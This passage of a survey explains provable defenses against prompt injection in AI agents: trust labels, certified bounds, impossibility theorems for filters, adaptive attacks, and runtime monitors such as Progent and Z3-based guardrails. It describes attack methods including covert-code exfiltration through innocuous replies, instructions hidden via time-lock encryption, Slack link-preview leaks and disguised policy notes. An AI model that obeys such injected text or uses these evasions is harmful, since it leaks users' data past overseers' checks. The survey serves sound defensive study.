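Suppose the model's input consists of the developer's instructions, then Maria's request to summarize her new mail, then the stranger's email. In GPT-type models, the internal states at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Because the email comes last, it cannot affect the internal states at the instructions or at Maria's request, even in an ordinary model with no defense. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing new unless trusted text follows untrusted text, for instance when Maria types another message after the email.

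But Maria cares about the answer, which the model generates one token at a time after reading the stranger's email. Under Gupta's rule, each generated token inherits the lowest trust level in its history. Every token of the answer is therefore at the email's level or below, and may draw on the email freely. The theorem does not cover these tokens, so the stranger can still influence the summary and any tool call the model writes.

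Giving the answer a high trust level would bring it under the theorem, but then the model could not use the email. Noninterference would require the summary to be the same whatever the email contained. This conflict comes from noninterference itself rather than a flaw in Gupta's proof, so a better mask would not remove it. Conventional software outside the model could still use the labels, for example by refusing to carry out a tool call with a low-trust label, but the guarantee would then come from that software.

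In Gupta's tests on Llama 3 8B, none of 346 attack prompts succeeded, compared with about half on the unprotected model. The time per answer rose from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. The theorem cannot explain why no attack succeeded, because most attacks succeed or fail in the answer. Gupta notes that the design does not defend against attacks between texts of the same trust level.

### How large a network can anyone verify?

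All these methods avoid analyzing what the network computes. The direct alternative is to bound the network's possible outputs, as interval bound propagation does for small classifiers.

By September 2026, this work had reached GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed bounds on the model's behavior from input to output. They believe they were the first to do so for a model of that size. They replaced plain ranges with a description of the possible values that also tracks how those values depend on each other. For 45 of 50 inputs, they certified that the model's most likely next token would stay ahead of the 19 runners-up. When they compared it with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could certify this for 20 of the 50 inputs.

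These certificates cover changes much smaller than replacing a word. Zhang and colleagues allowed the numbers representing each token to vary by only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the range contains no text except the original. The certificates also cover only the next token, and an email has hundreds of tokens. Beyond the first layer, they rely partly on an error estimate from random samples, which Zhang and colleagues doubled for safety. A search found no counterexamples, but the doubled estimate is not a proven limit on the error.

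They also tried GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, but only for the attention in one early layer. Each input took about 45 minutes. The method certified 41 percent of cases, while attacks failed to break 91 percent. Many of the missing certificates therefore probably reflect the method's imprecision rather than a weakness in the model. Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

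Part of the difficulty is mathematical. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies a single attention head, one of the units that compute the weighted averages. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. The problem is to find the largest change in a head's output when the numbers for each token can vary within given ranges. If the token doing the reading can vary as well as the tokens it reads, this is NP-hard even with two tokens, so most computer scientists believe no fast method can always find the exact answer. Once the attention scores can vary by more than a certain amount, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard.

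There is still hope for verifying text, because an attacker chooses from a finite vocabulary rather than a continuous range. For lists of permitted token substitutions, Ataei shows how to efficiently compute the exact worst case for one attention head. But the exact method does not extend to a whole language model, which feeds the output of many heads through further layers. Ataei tested the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time.

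### What would the proof have to show?

Even someone who could analyze a model of any size would need to specify which outputs it must never produce. For SQL injection, a grammar could specify most of them. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) define a set of forbidden answers but say that nobody can list its members in practice. They replace the set with an oracle, which is anything that labels an answer harmful or harmless, such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator.

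With an oracle in place, researchers can prove bounds on how often a model gives harmful answers to one fixed prompt. They get an upper bound by sampling answers. If none of 1,000 samples is harmful, the true probability is below about 0.5 percent, with 99 percent confidence. For a lower bound, they search the tree of possible answers, which branches at each token, and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. Any harmful answers the search misses can only raise the true total, so the lower bound is always valid for that oracle. The lower bound is useful for testing because it proves that a model is at least that dangerous, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

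Both bounds apply only to a single prompt. If the stranger changes one word of the email, they must be recalculated, and an upper bound for every possible email would require the kind of worst-case analysis that is not yet feasible.

The lower bound also requires that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. A list of banned words meets this requirement, because later words cannot remove an earlier one. A judgment of meaning may not, because later words can change how earlier ones are understood. For example, "To steal the car, smash the window" looks like criminal advice, but continuing the sentence with "and press the triangle button" suggests that it describes a video game.

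A proof of this kind is therefore about the oracle's labels. If the oracle is a classifier that accepts a cleverly worded harmful answer, that answer counts as harmless in the upper bound, which may then be far too low even though the mathematics is correct. For Maria's assistant, the oracle would also need her request as input.

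## Can a filter that judges meaning ever be proved complete?

If an oracle labeled every text correctly, Maria's developer could use it for more than testing. It could check each incoming email and discard any it labeled hostile. A program that accepts or rejects incoming text by judging its content is called a *filter*, and it is often a language model itself.

A filter is *sound* if it never accepts a hostile text and *complete* if it never rejects a harmless one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a filter that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Several researchers have published proofs that, under certain conditions, no filter can be both. How much these proofs matter to Maria depends on their assumptions about the model, the filter and the person who receives the text.

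### Cohen's virus

The oldest argument of this kind concerns computer viruses. In November 1983 Fred Cohen, then a doctoral student, wrote a virus as an experiment for a security seminar. In each of five trials on a Unix system, it gave him full control in under an hour. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a detector could recognize every virus by reading its code. If such a detector, D, existed, someone could write a program that runs D on its own code and then does the opposite of what D predicts. The program would do nothing if D labeled it a virus, and would infect other programs if D labeled it harmless. D would be wrong in both cases, so no detector can be right about every program. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*.

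Cohen pointed out that one can write a detector for any particular virus and a virus that evades any particular detector. His example virus had the number 1234567 in its first line, so a search for that number would find the virus until its author changed the number. The proof doesn't show that detectors fail often.

Cohen also considered watching what programs do instead of reading their code, but a virus uses the same ordinary computer services as legitimate programs. A compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Similarly, forwarding an email is sometimes what Maria wants.

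Cohen (1987) did find a form of protection that needs no detector. *Computer Viruses* traces the spread of viruses to three features of a system: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and their computers can run it as a program. Limiting these features limits how far an infection can go. For example, a mail system that can only display messages and is cut off from all other software cannot spread a virus. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, but that it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. Some recent agent designs isolate only the untrusted text, which gives up less of that benefit.

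### From programs to ordinary text

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Cohen's kind of result to almost everything a program might do. If a property depends on a program's behavior and not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters for language models. Language models read and write code, so some of the texts a filter must judge are programs. Suppose the filter's rule depends on what a program would do, as a ban on malware does. A filter that judged every text correctly would then judge every program correctly, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible.

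Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that checks whether each even number from four upward is the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. A stranger could email Maria's assistant and ask it to run the same search, then forward the salary messages if it ever finds an exception. To prove that the email will never cause a leak, a filter would have to prove the conjecture.

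In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show that if a model can output any text at all, a perfect filter, meaning one that is both sound and complete, exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text follows the rule. When no algorithm can, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and every sound filter rejects infinitely many harmless ones. If a filter made only finitely many mistakes, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible for such a rule.

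A rule that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but a rule against false statements of arithmetic or a rule about what programs do is not. Maria's case involves a rule about what a text leads its reader to do. Amer and colleagues prove that this kind of rule is also undecidable, but only for a reader who carries out any program exactly as described, with unlimited time and memory. They stress that their result is not a theorem about persuasion, and that an agent doesn't become such a reader just by reading documents.

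Rice's theorem shows only that every filter will fail on some emails that describe computations. Neither of Maria's two hostile emails describes a computation, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches both.

### Any harmless sentence could be a code

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem applies even when texts have a maximum length, and it concerns filters on a model's output, such as the mail that Maria's assistant sends. Suppose the stranger's email asks the assistant to answer "We open at nine" if Maria's best-paid employee earns more than 50,000, and "We open at ten" otherwise. Both answers look harmless, but the stranger learns from either one whether that salary is above 50,000.

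The theorem makes three assumptions:

- the model can apply any reversible rewriting to its output if someone describes it;
- the recipient may know how to reverse the rewriting, and the filter cannot tell which rewritings the recipient knows;
- a text counts as forbidden if the recipient can turn it back into a forbidden text.

Suppose a filter permits text A and forbids text B. Consider the rewriting that swaps A and B and leaves every other text unchanged. A model that was about to output B would output A instead, and a recipient who knows about the swap would read it as B. By the third assumption, the filter must then forbid A, which contradicts the supposition that it permits A. The filter must therefore permit every text or none.

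The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption. That assumption makes a text forbidden because of what some recipient might know, and almost any text could be a code for something. Amer and colleagues note that if the forbidden texts are a fixed set and outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists, because a finite list is enough. This doesn't contradict Glukhov's theorem, where the forbidden texts depend on the recipient.

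The swap in the proof also has a weakness as a code. To reverse it, the recipient needs a note that A stands for B, and so already has B. If B is a recipe for a bomb, the recipient learns nothing new. A cipher such as "shift every letter by three places" doesn't have this weakness, because it works for any text without containing it. Codes for private facts don't have it either, because the stranger can decide in advance which fact each answer about opening hours will stand for, without knowing which fact is true. The theorem is therefore more worrying for the data in Maria's mailbox than for general knowledge.

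In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, the filter permits only two outputs. The attacker lets one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and asks for a secret one binary digit at a time. Seventeen replies about opening hours can reveal any salary below 131,072.

A filter that also reads the stranger's email could look for the request to use a code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover filters that see both input and output. But such a filter would have to recognize every way of describing a code, including descriptions in the form of programs, so Rice's theorem applies again. Glukhov and colleagues also observed in 2023 that models often made mistakes when asked to transform text, but a model that can run code doesn't have this problem.

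### Puzzles that a fast filter has no time to solve

A filter has to check every message, so developers usually make it smaller and faster than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses *time-lock puzzles* to prove a limit on such filters. A time-lock puzzle locks a message so that anybody can open it, but only after a set amount of computation.

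The standard puzzle, which Rivest and colleagues published in 1996, uses repeated squaring. Choose two primes, such as 7 and 11, and multiply them to get 77. Start with 2, square it again and again, and after each step keep only the remainder on division by 77. Ten squarings give

> 2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

Every step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the work. But the person who chose the primes has a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Someone who knows the primes can divide this exponent by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use the remainder instead. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16, the same answer. In a real puzzle the primes are so large that nobody else can find them from their product. The sender can therefore lock a message quickly, while everyone else has to do all the squarings, possibly billions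 of them.

The attacker in Ball's proof encrypts a hostile instruction, using the puzzle's solution as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the result looks like random digits. The attacker then hides these digits in an innocent-looking message. A program that writes friendly emails makes many random choices, such as whether to begin with "Hi" or "Hello", and the attacker uses the encrypted digits to make those choices instead, so the finished email reads like any other.

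The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe. For any program that writes sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a language model such that the attacker's prompts make the model produce harmful output. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones. The model in the proof recovers the digits encoded in the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

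Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived. No ordinary assistant searches a greeting for encrypted orders. The theorem shows that a model of this kind could exist, so no fast filter that doesn't look inside the model can be guaranteed to work for every model. It leaves open whether a filter could work for the model Maria uses. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their proof doesn't establish this.

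They reply that contrived attacks often become real. In 2016 a thief stole more than 60 million dollars by exploiting a weakness in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed only theoretical. A simpler version of the problem doesn't need a strange model. If Maria's assistant can read a language or cipher that the filter cannot, a hostile email written in it may get through. A filter as capable as the assistant would close this gap, but its developers would then have to make sure that the filter itself behaves as intended.

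In the output-filter theorem, the difficulty comes instead from a puzzle in the output. For every model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful. No feasible filter can tell these outputs from the first model's, even with more computing time than either model, because the puzzle can be solved only with the standard of harm. Ball and colleagues compare this standard to nature, where a text's consequences become clear once someone acts on it. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm drop certain clients.

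Some harms are plausibly this hard to foresee. But the harmful message in the proof is locked in a puzzle that would take any real reader far too long to solve, so the text is harmful only under the definition used.

### Filters that rewrite prompts

Some filters rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of rejecting it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on these filters and checked the proof with Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Suppose each prompt has a danger score, and a prompt is safe if its score is below 0.5. Suppose also that the filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning similar prompts get similar rewrites. Since it leaves prompts with scores of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, by continuity it must also leave unchanged some prompt with a score of exactly 0.5, which isn't safe.

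Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions exclude most filters in use. Bhatt and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover filters that may reject a prompt, or discontinuous ones such as blocklists and classifiers. The argument also requires a space of prompts without gaps, but text has gaps. For example, no prompt lies halfway between "forward it" and "do not forward it". Bhatt and colleagues get around this by fitting a continuous surface through real prompts, but the filter's point of failure may then lie between prompts, where an attacker has no text to send.

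If the set of possible texts is finite, a filter that makes every prompt safe must provably sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is a weak objection to such a filter, because a defender wants it to remove the hostile part of a prompt.

### Does it help that real emails are short?

Maria's assistant reads emails of limited length, so the number of possible emails is finite. A complete list of correct verdicts therefore exists in principle, and undecidability is no longer an obstacle. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible 100-word emails, too many to list. The remaining question is whether a faster method could give the same verdicts.

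For viruses, there is probably no detector that is both always fast and always correct. In the early 2000s the computer scientist Spinellis described a virus of limited length that carries a logical formula with, say, 30 variables. Each new copy tries the next combination of true and false values and records whether any combination so far has satisfied the formula. To tell whether a copy marked "satisfied" really descends from the original virus, a detector has to determine whether any of the billion or so combinations works. This is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Spinellis added that a detector could quickly catch the whole family by ignoring the mark and flagging every program of that form. It would raise some false alarms, but users would probably tolerate them.

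Pérez-Acle proved a similar result for programs with a time limit. A checker can always find out whether a program does anything forbidden in its first million steps by running it for a million steps, but it cannot always be much faster. If it could, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts before time runs out. A checker that is never wrong therefore needs roughly the whole time limit for some programs, so it might as well run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage.

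These hard cases are rare unless someone creates them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 percent performed a forbidden action. Watching each program for 32 steps missed at most 0.2 percent of the harmful ones, and watching for 128 steps missed none. Amer and colleagues prove a related result for text. If texts arrive at random with fixed probabilities, there is always a sound filter that wrongly rejects as small a share of them as anyone likes. The filter accepts a long enough list of common harmless texts, so it can make infinitely many mistakes and still be right nearly all the time.

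A low average error rate doesn't limit the damage, because hostile emails don't arrive at random. An attacker looks for the filter's mistakes and can reuse any that work.

### Rejecting whatever cannot be proved safe

The theorems about undecidable rules all allow a filter that is sound but incomplete. Programmers use such filters every day. For example, a type checker rejects a program that tries to add a number to a word, even if the faulty line would never run. It rejects some harmless programs, but any program that passes is free of that kind of error. Pérez-Acle also cites the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

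He showed that every sound rulebook fails to certify some harmless program not much longer than the rulebook itself. The program searches for a proof that the rulebook certifies it, and does something forbidden if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify such a program, so the program never finds a proof and is harmless. In his tests, the program was about 940 characters longer than the rulebook.

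Few people need a program like that, and a programmer whose useful program fails the check can usually rewrite it until it passes. Incompleteness therefore causes little trouble for code, but it causes much more for email. Maria's customers don't know the filter's rules and won't rewrite a complaint five times to satisfy them. It is also harder to prove anything about the filter, because a type checker relies on an exact definition of what each instruction does, and nobody has an exact definition of what an English sentence does to a language model.

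The text a filter can prove harmless mostly comes from a small fixed set, such as dates, order numbers and menu choices. Maria could replace her public email address with a form that accepts only such entries. The stranger could no longer write an instruction, but customers also couldn't explain what was wrong with a delivery. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme version in which every input and output comes from a pre-approved list, and note that the language model then works as a large lookup table.

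Cohen predicted this kind of decline in 1987, arguing that rules that err on the side of caution keep blocking legitimate sharing and push a system toward isolation. Amer and colleagues add that a rejection can itself be dangerous. If a supplier warns Maria about a fraud and quotes the fraudulent message, a cautious filter may delete the warning.

An even simpler obstacle, independent of Rice's theorem and cryptography, is that the same words can be routine from one sender and an attack from another, as with the request to forward the salary messages to Jonas. A filter that sees only the words must treat both emails alike, so to be sound it must reject both, however much computing time it has. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) similarly argues, though informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack that relies on a false claim of approval without blocking some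 legitimate messages.

For Maria, this is the most important argument, because it applies to ordinary emails and ordinary models. It also shows that a filter can separate some cases with identical text if it has information about who sent the email and what Maria asked for, provided that this information comes from a source the attacker cannot forge.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Most filters in use are neither sound nor complete. They are classifiers that developers have trained on examples of hostile and harmless text, and the evidence that they work comes from test scores. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable those scores are by attacking twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting the attack after every failure. For most of these defenses, the developers had originally reported that almost no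 attacks succeeded. Against the adaptive attacks, most of them failed more than 90 percent of the time.

Four of the twelve were filters. An automated search got past three of them in over 90 percent of cases and past the fourth in 71 percent. The search could see how confident the filter was after each attempt, which a stranger writing to Maria probably couldn't. But Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every case tested, even with limited feedback.

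One text that fooled a filter looked like a note about company policy. It claimed that anyone who reschedules an appointment must log the change by deleting a certain temporary file. The wording isn't suspicious, and the claim might be true at some company. Nasr and colleagues concluded that filters could not catch such texts without raising many more false alarms. They found by experiment the same problem that the request about Jonas raises.

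Nasr and colleagues did not prove that every filter will fail, and their results predate any filter released in 2026. They still consider filters useful because filters are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Some rules that no filter can enforce by reading text are easy to enforce later, just before an action takes effect. Amer and colleagues prove that if software sees every action at that point and can stop it, the software can block exactly the actions on a forbidden list. The check on Maria's address list works this way, so nobody has to predict from an email's text whether it will cause a leak.

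## Can an agent's tool calls be checked against formal rules?

A tool call consists of a tool's name and a few labeled values, such as a recipient and a message body, so ordinary software can check it against a rule. A *runtime monitor* is trusted conventional software that allows or denies each tool call before it takes effect, according to a set of written rules called its *policy*. The monitor checks the call, not the email that prompted it. If the policy allows messages only to listed addresses, the monitor blocks a message to any other address, regardless of what the email says.

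Maria's list is close to the simplest possible policy. A monitor can also record earlier calls, which lets it enforce rules such as "no email after opening the salary folder".

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

The standard answer comes from *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) by Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell (not Bruce Schneier, who wrote about semantic attacks the same year). Schneider considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has information only about the current run so far, not about what the program will do later or what it would have done with other inputs.

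Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing afterward can repair it. One of his examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, to record whether a file has been read. It allows every step until the first read, and then no longer allows sending.

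A rule that a seller must provide a service once a customer has paid is not a safety property. At no step has the seller definitely broken it, because the seller could still provide the service next. A monitor can block every other action until the seller provides the service, but the seller can then do nothing. For the same reason, no monitor can guarantee that every complaint to Maria's firm gets an answer. With a one-day deadline, any violation would happen at a definite time, but the monitor still couldn't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing.

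A monitor also cannot enforce exactly the rule that secrets must not influence outgoing messages, because checking that rule requires comparing runs with different secrets. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, but this blocks some harmless messages. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extended the analysis to monitors that suppress or insert single actions without halting the program. Similarly, agent monitors often refuse one call, return an error message and let the agent try something else.

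The monitor must see every relevant step, and the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. Schneider also warned that a ban on sending depends on how the policy defines "send". A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and whoever writes the policy has to find them all.

### A leak through a link preview

An early monitor for language-model agents shows how hard that can be. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyzer built at the company Invariant Labs. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to read a spreadsheet of customer feedback, summarize the five most negative comments, and send the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. Only the user will receive the message, so a leak seems impossible.

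But Slack shows link previews by default, which requires fetching the linked page. An attacker can use the feedback form to ask the agent to include a link in its summary, with the spreadsheet's contents encoded in the web address. If the agent complies, Slack fetches the page and the attacker's server logs the contents. Balunović and colleagues extracted a document this way from two widely used agent systems, and the providers fixed the problem after hearing about it.

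They also ran a prompt injection detector on five sample comments. It flagged a harmless comment that mentioned a token, with a score of 99 percent, and labeled the comment with the hostile link as safe.

Their analyzer ignores the wording. It keeps a record of all messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and before each new call it searches the record for events that match a rule. Simplified to one type of document, the rule for this case is:

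```
raise "Data leakage risk" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    out.tool is tool:gsheets_read
    call is tool:send_slack_message({link_preview: true})
```

The arrow means that the first event comes before the second. The analyzer handles the agent's steps as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the spreadsheet | Allowed. The output matches the rule's first condition. |
| Summarize the comments | Allowed. |
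| Send the Slack message with previews on | Blocked. The call matches the second condition and comes after the read. |

The analyzer would allow the same message with previews off, and Slack would not fetch the link. Any call the analyzer allows is guaranteed to violate none of the policy's rules, whatever comment an attacker submits. The rule is in effect Schneider's ban on sending after reading a file, with a link preview counted as sending. It tracks only the order of events, so it also blocks a Slack message unrelated to the spreadsheet.

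The rule may still miss some calls that turn previews on. It matches calls that set previews to "true", but Slack also turns them on by default when the model leaves that setting out. The rule matches such a call only if the software fills in the default before the analyzer checks the call.

### Rules that change with the task

One policy rarely suits every task. Maria's assistant needs to send email when she asks it to write to a customer, but sending email is suspicious when she asks it to summarize her inbox. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write a new policy for each task and revise it as the agent works.

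A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on its arguments, in a standard format called JSON Schema. "Forbid" rules take priority, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule covers. In the main example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes to allow three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts Slack messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, which may lead the model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

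Progent checks every proposed policy change with Z3, an SMT solver. An SMT solver is a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that there are none. Z3 looks for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If no such call exists, the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Forwarding the inbox is a new permission, so adding it needs approval even if the model was fooled into proposing it.

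Shi and colleagues prove *monotonic confinement*, meaning that the set of allowed calls can shrink but never grow between approvals. The proof is immediate because the solver checks this at every change. It assumes that nothing bypasses the monitor and that the solver's translation of the rules is correct. How useful confinement is also depends on whether the first policy is sensible and whether somebody refuses hostile proposals.

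With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on Agent Security Bench. In these tests, however, the software approved every request for new permissions, to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement offers no protection then, so the figures mainly measure how well a language model writes policies. When Shi and colleagues kept the first policy unchanged throughout, 2.5 percent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every request, no attacks succeeded, and only 6 percent of policy changes needed approval.

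### Stating an action as a formula

Progent uses the Z3 solver to compare policies with each other. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply Z3 to each action. They say their framework makes agents express their intentions in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. In the prototype, the model fills in a form with fixed fields, and conventional code translates the form into a formula. Because the model doesn't write the formula itself, it can't describe one action in the formula and carry out another.

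The solver receives this formula together with the system's current state and a list of permanent rules, which Wu and colleagues call axioms. If all of them can be true at once, the action goes ahead, and if they contradict each other, the monitor blocks it. In the main example, an agent with privilege level 1 may pay out at most 500 a day, and only an agent with level 10 or above may change that limit. The rules are:

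> total paid ≤ limit
>
> if limit ≠ 500, then privilege ≥ 10

Suppose an attacker wants 550 and tries to get it in smaller payments:

| Requested action | State it would produce | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 300 | total 300, limit 500 | allowed |
| Pay 150 | total 450, limit 500 | allowed |
| Pay 100 | total 550, limit 500 | blocked |
| Raise the limit to 1,000 | limit 1,000, privilege 1 | blocked |

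Wu and colleagues prove by induction that every state the system reaches satisfies the axioms. The starting state satisfies them, a blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and an allowed action leads to a state that the solver has found consistent with them. The proof assumes that neither the model nor an attacker can change the axioms, that every action goes through the monitor, and that executing an action has exactly the effects its formula describes.

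The proof also needs a condition that is missing from the theorem. The solver checks whether the action *can* be consistent with the axioms, which is weaker than checking that it *must* be. The two checks are equivalent in the payment example because every number is fixed. But if a payment is in a foreign currency and the formula leaves the exchange rate open, the solver can pick a rate that keeps the total under 500, and the monitor approves a payment that may come to 600. The usual remedy is to have the solver search for a way to break the axioms, and to allow the action only if there is none.

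Wu and colleagues tested the payment scenario with six models as the agent. Their monitor made no mistakes with five of them, and the sixth produced no valid runs. A language model acting as judge was right between 43 and 100 percent of the time. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations, not a benchmark. The example is also easy, since any program that kept a running total would have caught the split payments.

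In a second test, an agent had twelve rounds to move confidential data from an internal network to the internet. One axiom barred any session that had read confidential data from switching to the public network, which is again Schneider's ban on sending after reading. The agent read the data but failed to get it out and gave up, calling its position a "catch-22".

### When the facts are uncertain

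All these rules use facts that software can look up, such as an amount or a tool's name. A policy may also depend on whether a file contains personal information, and a classifier that checks for this makes mistakes. Invariant's language lets a rule call such a classifier, but the guarantee then covers only how the rule uses the classifier's output, not whether that output is correct.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) put a limit on the resulting risk. They write policies in Datalog, a language of simple rules that derive new facts from known ones, and attach probabilities to the known facts. In their example, an agent removes sensitive details from file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability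 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. The merged file is sensitive if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and the tool fails.

If the three facts are independent, the calculation is

> A leaks: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
>
> A or B leaks: 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But they may not be independent. The tool might fail only when A is sensitive, which raises the first figure to 0.1. If these failures also occur only when B is harmless, the two risks add, giving 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks any risk of 0.3 or more would therefore stop the file in the worst case, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

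Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of true and false facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead use semidefinite programming, an optimization method, and track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the result is never below the true worst case. Every real set of probabilities satisfies the simplified conditions, so dropping the others can only raise the maximum.

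In tests on short sequences of commands and tool calls from two agent benchmarks, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and at least 98 percent of the actions it blocked were over the limit. On one benchmark, a calculation that assumed independence caught 83 to 96 percent of the actions over the limit when given the same upper bounds on each probability. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. The probabilities in these tests were random numbers, so the results show that the approximation is close but don't show that the method would stop real leaks.

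The theorem also assumes that attackers cannot change the error rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state this assumption but leave its justification to others. It is the assumption most likely to fail against semantic attacks. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated filters that had looked nearly perfect in their developers' tests. A detector that normally misses one salary table in ten may miss all of them if the stranger first asks the assistant to write the figures as a poem.

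Long tasks are also difficult because the worst-case risk adds up. If 50 files each have a 2 percent chance of being sensitive and nothing is known about how these chances are related, the chance that a message combining them is sensitive could be as high as 100 percent. The monitor would then block the message even though each file is almost certainly harmless.

### A proof is only as good as its policy

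Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system proves that an agent violates none of the stated axioms, which doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves safely. If the policy's author forgets a rule, the agent can do harm without violating any of them.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) tested this kind of check on an agent working with files in an isolated environment. Lean, a proof checker, verified that each action met a list of written preconditions. When Koomullil injected unsafe actions, the system blocked 67 percent of them, short of his 95 percent target, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 28 percent. The system blocked no legitimate deletions. Lean made no errors, but the preconditions lacked clauses that would have ruled out the remaining third of the unsafe actions.

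A rule can also mean something other than what its author intended. One example from Balunović and colleagues is meant to stop an agent from emailing anyone after it reads a document with personal information, unless the recipient owns the document. As printed, the rule raises an error when the recipient *is* the owner and allows the email to everyone else. An analyzer could enforce this rule perfectly and still let the agent leak every such document.

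Many organizations have never stated their requirements precisely enough to write these rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety (2026)* reports that most existing agent benchmarks specify no verifiable security requirement. When a benchmark does specify one, simple rules can often enforce it without making the agent less useful, though some requirements still need a model's judgment.

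Having a language model write the policy saves work but adds a source of error. If the model misunderstands Maria's request, the monitor will enforce the wrong policy. Drafting is riskier when the model also reads untrusted content. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* objects that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The solver's check addresses this only by passing the decision to an approver. In the example with Alice's to-do list, the legitimate request for new permissions and the hostile one both result from reading email, so the solver classes both as expansions and cannot determine which one the user would want.

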